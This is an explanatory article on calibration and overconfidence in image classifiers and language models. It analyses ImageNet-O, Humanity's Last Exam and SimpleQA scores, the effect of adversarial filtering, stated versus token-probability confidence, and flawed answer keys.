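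### What "accuracy" on ImageNet-O means

A classifier limited to the ImageNet-1K classes gets every ImageNet-O photograph wrong by definition, yet some recent papers report accuracy on this set. *CLIMP* (Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) reports 49.8% and 48.1% for two versions of its vision-language model. It presents these scores as evidence of robustness because a CLIP model trained on 167 times as much data scored 42.3%.

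A score like this can mean opposite things, depending on which labels count as correct:

- **The real contents of the photographs.** A vision-language model can choose from any list of names, so researchers could include "verdigris" and ask whether the model recognises it. A higher score would then be better. But this would test recognition, and would not show whether the model becomes less confident when the right name is missing from the list.
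- **The familiar classes that fooled ResNet-50.** Here a photograph of verdigris would count as correct if the model called it a "jigsaw puzzle". A higher score would mean that the model repeats more of ResNet-50's mistakes, so a lower score would be better.

We can't tell from the scores which labels apply, but they give some reason for doubt. The version of CLIMP that scored 49.8% on ImageNet-O got only 15.6% of ImageNet-A right, compared with 47.8% for the CLIP model that Jiang and colleagues tested. It would be surprising if a model that struggles with unusual photographs of common things were especially good at naming rarer things. Without knowing the labels, we can't treat 49.8% as a sign of robustness or compare it with the early networks' AUPR scores.

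To use ImageNet-O as Hendrycks and colleagues intended, researchers would give a vision-language model only the names of the 200 familiar classes and test whether it is less confident on ImageNet-O than on ordinary photographs from those classes. The objects in ImageNet-O might still be familiar to the model, even though their names are not on the list. A model trained on billions of web images has probably seen many pictures of verdigris, for example.

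## Do language models show the same pattern on filtered questions?

Large language models write text instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes, but they too were severely overconfident on questions selected because models had answered them wrongly. Most still are in 2026, although a few have improved a lot. The main example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 academic questions from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on ImageNet-A, is one of the exam's organisers.

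### Questions that several models got wrong

Nearly 1,000 experts competed for $500,000 in prizes by writing questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The organisers first tried each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, adding o1-mini and o1-preview if the question had no image. A question that called for a short exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed.

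Of more than 70,000 submissions, about 13,000 passed the adversarial filter, which used models from three companies. The filter selected questions only by whether the models' answers were wrong, not by how confident those answers were. Human reviewers chose the final questions from those that passed, and the organisers later removed some that a web search could easily answer.

The prompt calls for an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. Another model, o3-mini, then extracts the answer and the number and compares the answer with the official one. If a response contains no number, its confidence counts as 100%, which overstates the model's confidence. The scoring program groups the answers by stated confidence and computes the RMS calibration error, the measure Hendrycks and colleagues used for ImageNet-A.

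### Scores from 2025 to 2026

The first five rows of the table are from Phan and colleagues. The next four are Scale's results as of 1 May 2026, listed in Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* article. The last two are from the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page in December 2026.

| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Highest possible average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
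| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6% | 82% | 89% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 83% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.4% | 51% | 97% |
| Most accurate entry, December 2026 | 54.8% | 39% | 94% |
| Best-calibrated entry, December 2026 | 46.5% | 20% | 67% |

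The last column is accuracy plus RMS calibration error. This sum is an upper limit on average confidence, because average confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than that error.

If a model's stated confidence stayed the same while its accuracy rose by 30 points, its average overconfidence would fall by 30 points. From Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy rose by 42 points and calibration error fell by 37, so the extra right answers could account for the whole improvement in calibration. From o1 to GPT-5.4 Pro, accuracy rose by 36 points and calibration error fell by 45. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.7, accuracy rose by 32 points and calibration error fell by 37. The last two comparisons suggest a small improvement in calibration beyond what higher accuracy would explain.

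The best-calibrated entry is a much clearer case. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so the average gap between confidence and accuracy is at least the square of the RMS error. For o1, that minimum is 0.83², or about 69 percentage points. If o1 was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence was at least 77%. The best-calibrated entry's average confidence was at most 67%, even though it got almost six times as many questions right, so its better calibration must come partly from being less sure of its answers.

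Accuracy also can't explain the differences between models of the same period. The best-calibrated entry and Gemini 3.1 Pro have almost the same accuracy, but their calibration errors are 20% and 51%. On the August 2025 version of Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, one model had 20.3% accuracy and a calibration error of 34%, while another had 21.6% accuracy and a calibration error of 72%. In April 2025, Scale AI noticed that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were significantly better calibrated than their predecessors.

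Scale Labs also lists accuracy, but not calibration error, for a version of the exam called Diamond. Gemini 4 Argon got 53.2% on it, and the top score was 60.6%.

Some uses of the calibration error don't account for how much it depends on accuracy. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, miscalibration on Humanity's Last Exam is one of six tests in an index that ranks models by risk. A model can improve on that test just by answering more questions correctly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects to using the error to measure hallucination, meaning confidently invented answers. A model that made up every answer but gave each one 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero.

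### How much of this comes from the filter?

The filter models would have looked overconfident on this exam even if they were calibrated on ordinary questions, because the exam consists of their mistakes. But this selection probably can't explain all of their overconfidence. A calibrated model would have to answer 130,000 questions to make 13,000 errors at 90% confidence, and only about 70,000 were submitted. If it made 13,000 errors on 70,000 questions, its average confidence on those errors could be at most about 81%.

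By the same limits as for o1, GPT-4o's average on the final exam was between 82% and 92%. This is an indication rather than proof, because the lower end is very close to 81% and the calculation assumes that the official answers were right and that the reviewers did not happen to favour questions that models had missed confidently.

Tests on a wider range of questions are better evidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) reports a preregistered study, in which the researchers fixed their plan before collecting data. Across diverse tasks, current models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. The models were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. A test filtered for difficulty therefore covers the tasks where models are most overconfident.

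ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, also found that accuracy and calibration can diverge. They asked 15 leading models to state their confidence and scored it with the Brier score. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing, despite reasonable accuracy.

### SimpleQA and two ways of measuring confidence

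SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, used a milder filter, described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). The question writers saw answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept a question if at least one answer was wrong, even if the other three were right.

Scores were therefore higher than on Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-4o got 38.2% right and o1-preview 42.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't used in the filtering, got 28.9% right but declined to answer 35% of the questions. Of the questions it attempted, it got 44.5% right, compared with 38.0% for GPT-4o. The difference might be because the filtering lowered GPT-4o's score more, or because Claude skipped the questions it was least likely to get right.

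The researchers measured the confidence of four OpenAI models in two ways. First, they asked each model for its best guess and its confidence as a percentage. Accuracy rose with stated confidence, but all four models consistently overstated their confidence. The larger models were better calibrated than the smaller ones. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024), a similar test in Chinese, found that every model it evaluated was overconfident when stating a confidence above 50%.

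Second, they asked each question 100 times and counted how often the most common answer came up. If a model gives the same answer 70 times, its confidence by this measure is 70%. For o1-preview, this frequency roughly equaled accuracy.

On the same filtered questions, o1-preview was overconfident in its stated percentages but close to calibrated in how often it repeated an answer. Filtering alone therefore probably does not explain the stated overconfidence, unless the answer frequencies were too low relative to accuracy before filtering. The result also suggests the model had usable information about its own uncertainty that its stated percentages did not reflect.

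Asking 100 times takes far more compute than asking once. It also requires a way to decide when two answers are the same. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues matched the text, so two wordings of the same answer can count as different answers, which makes the measured frequency too low.

### A percentage written as text

An image classifier computes its confidence by applying softmax to its logits. A language model also uses softmax, but to choose the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. When it writes "Confidence: 90%", the softmax probability of the token "90" is the chance that the model writes that number, not the chance that its answer is right.

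The explanations for image classifiers therefore don't carry over directly. Growing logits can make a model more certain to write "90" rather than "80", but neither they nor the theorem about inputs far from the training data explains why it favours high numbers. Temperature scaling doesn't offer the same remedy, because a higher temperature makes the written percentages more varied but not necessarily lower or more accurate. A developer could instead correct the written numbers, for example by replacing "90%" with "60%" if such answers are right 60% of the time on held-out questions. Like temperature scaling, this may fail on new kinds of question.

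The probabilities of the answer's own tokens are a closer equivalent of softmax confidence. For an answer made of tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, the probability is

$$P(\text{answer}) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} p(t_j \mid \text{question},\, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})$$

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of one exact wording, so two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. The probability of the answer itself is the sum over all its wordings. If a model would write "Paris" with probability 0.6 and "the city of Paris" with probability 0.3, it gives the answer a probability of 0.9. Multiple-choice questions avoid the need for this sum because the answer is a single letter.

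Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, should help calibrate these probabilities. It minimises the same cross-entropy loss used to train image classifiers, but the model trains on much of the text only once, which tends to keep its confidence close to its accuracy.

Later training can undo this. Suppose a model gives answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B 40%, and training rewards it only for right answers. If it writes A with probability *q*, its expected reward is

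$$0.6\,q + 0.4\,(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2\,q$$

which is highest at *q* = 1. The reward pushes the model towards writing A every time, although A is right only 60% of the time. OpenAI reported such a loss of calibration for GPT-4 in 2023. On multiple-choice questions, the model's answer probabilities were well calibrated after pretraining and much less so after the later training.

In language models trained on human feedback, stated confidence can be a better guide than answer probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) compared the two and found that Claude 2's stated confidence was consistently better calibrated. Claude 1's stated confidence was less well calibrated than that of the GPT models, although its answer probabilities were at least as well calibrated as GPT-3.5's.

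These results are three years old, so they are weak evidence about the models of 2026. Researchers also can't always see the logits of closed models, which is one reason ConfidenceBench uses stated confidence.

### Wrong answer keys

Some apparent errors on Humanity's Last Exam are correct answers. If the official answer is wrong and a model gives the right answer with 95% confidence, the scoring program records an error at 95% confidence. This lowers the model's measured accuracy and makes its calibration look worse.

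The filter raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys, because such a question passes even if every model answers it correctly. If 3% of the 70,000 submissions, or 2,100, had wrong keys and all of them passed, they would make up 16% of the 13,000 questions that went to human review.

That review could not catch every error, because Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to verify a full solution if that would take more than about five minutes. In July 2025 the company FutureHouse published an audit of the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the company used independent experts and one of its own AI agents for searching scientific literature. The audit found that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

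The organisers give lower figures. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with the answer key on 15.4% of all the public questions, and on about 18% of a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. The second figure rises to 25%, closer to FutureHouse's result, if one dissenting expert counts as disagreement. Part of the dispute is therefore about how much disagreement makes a key wrong. The 30% figure also applies only to chemistry and biology, which make up less than a fifth of the exam.

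Wrong answer keys hardly affect the early calibration results but matter for recent ones. Suppose 15.4% of the keys are wrong, and a model is equally accurate on all questions but never matches a wrong key. If o1 scored 8.0%, its true accuracy was about 9.5%, and the difference is negligible next to its calibration error of 83%. The most accurate entry in December 2026 scored 54.8%, so its true accuracy would be about 65%. Even if its average stated confidence matched that, it would look overconfident by 10 points. For the best-calibrated entry, the same calculation gives 8.5 points, a large part of its 20% error.

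The effect could be even larger, because a question with a wrong answer key could pass the filter even if it was easy. If a model answered all of those questions correctly, the wrong keys could add as much as 15 points to its average overconfidence.

The organisers paid people to report errors until March 2025 and removed the questions with confirmed errors. They later started HLE-Rolling, a version that they keep correcting. Its September 2026 update also replaced some easy questions with harder ones. Scale Labs presents it as the successor to use once models reach the original's "noise ceiling". With 15.4% of the answer keys wrong, a perfect model would score about 85% on the original. *HLE-Verified* (2026) separately checks and revises the questions and measures how the flawed ones bias both accuracy and calibration.

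SimpleQA has far fewer wrong answer keys. A question entered the set only if two people independently gave the same answer, and a third person then answered 1,000 of the questions as a check. From this, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty, mostly because they are ambiguous, have several correct answers or rely on conflicting sources. A 3% error rate can add at most 3 percentage points to a model's average overconfidence.
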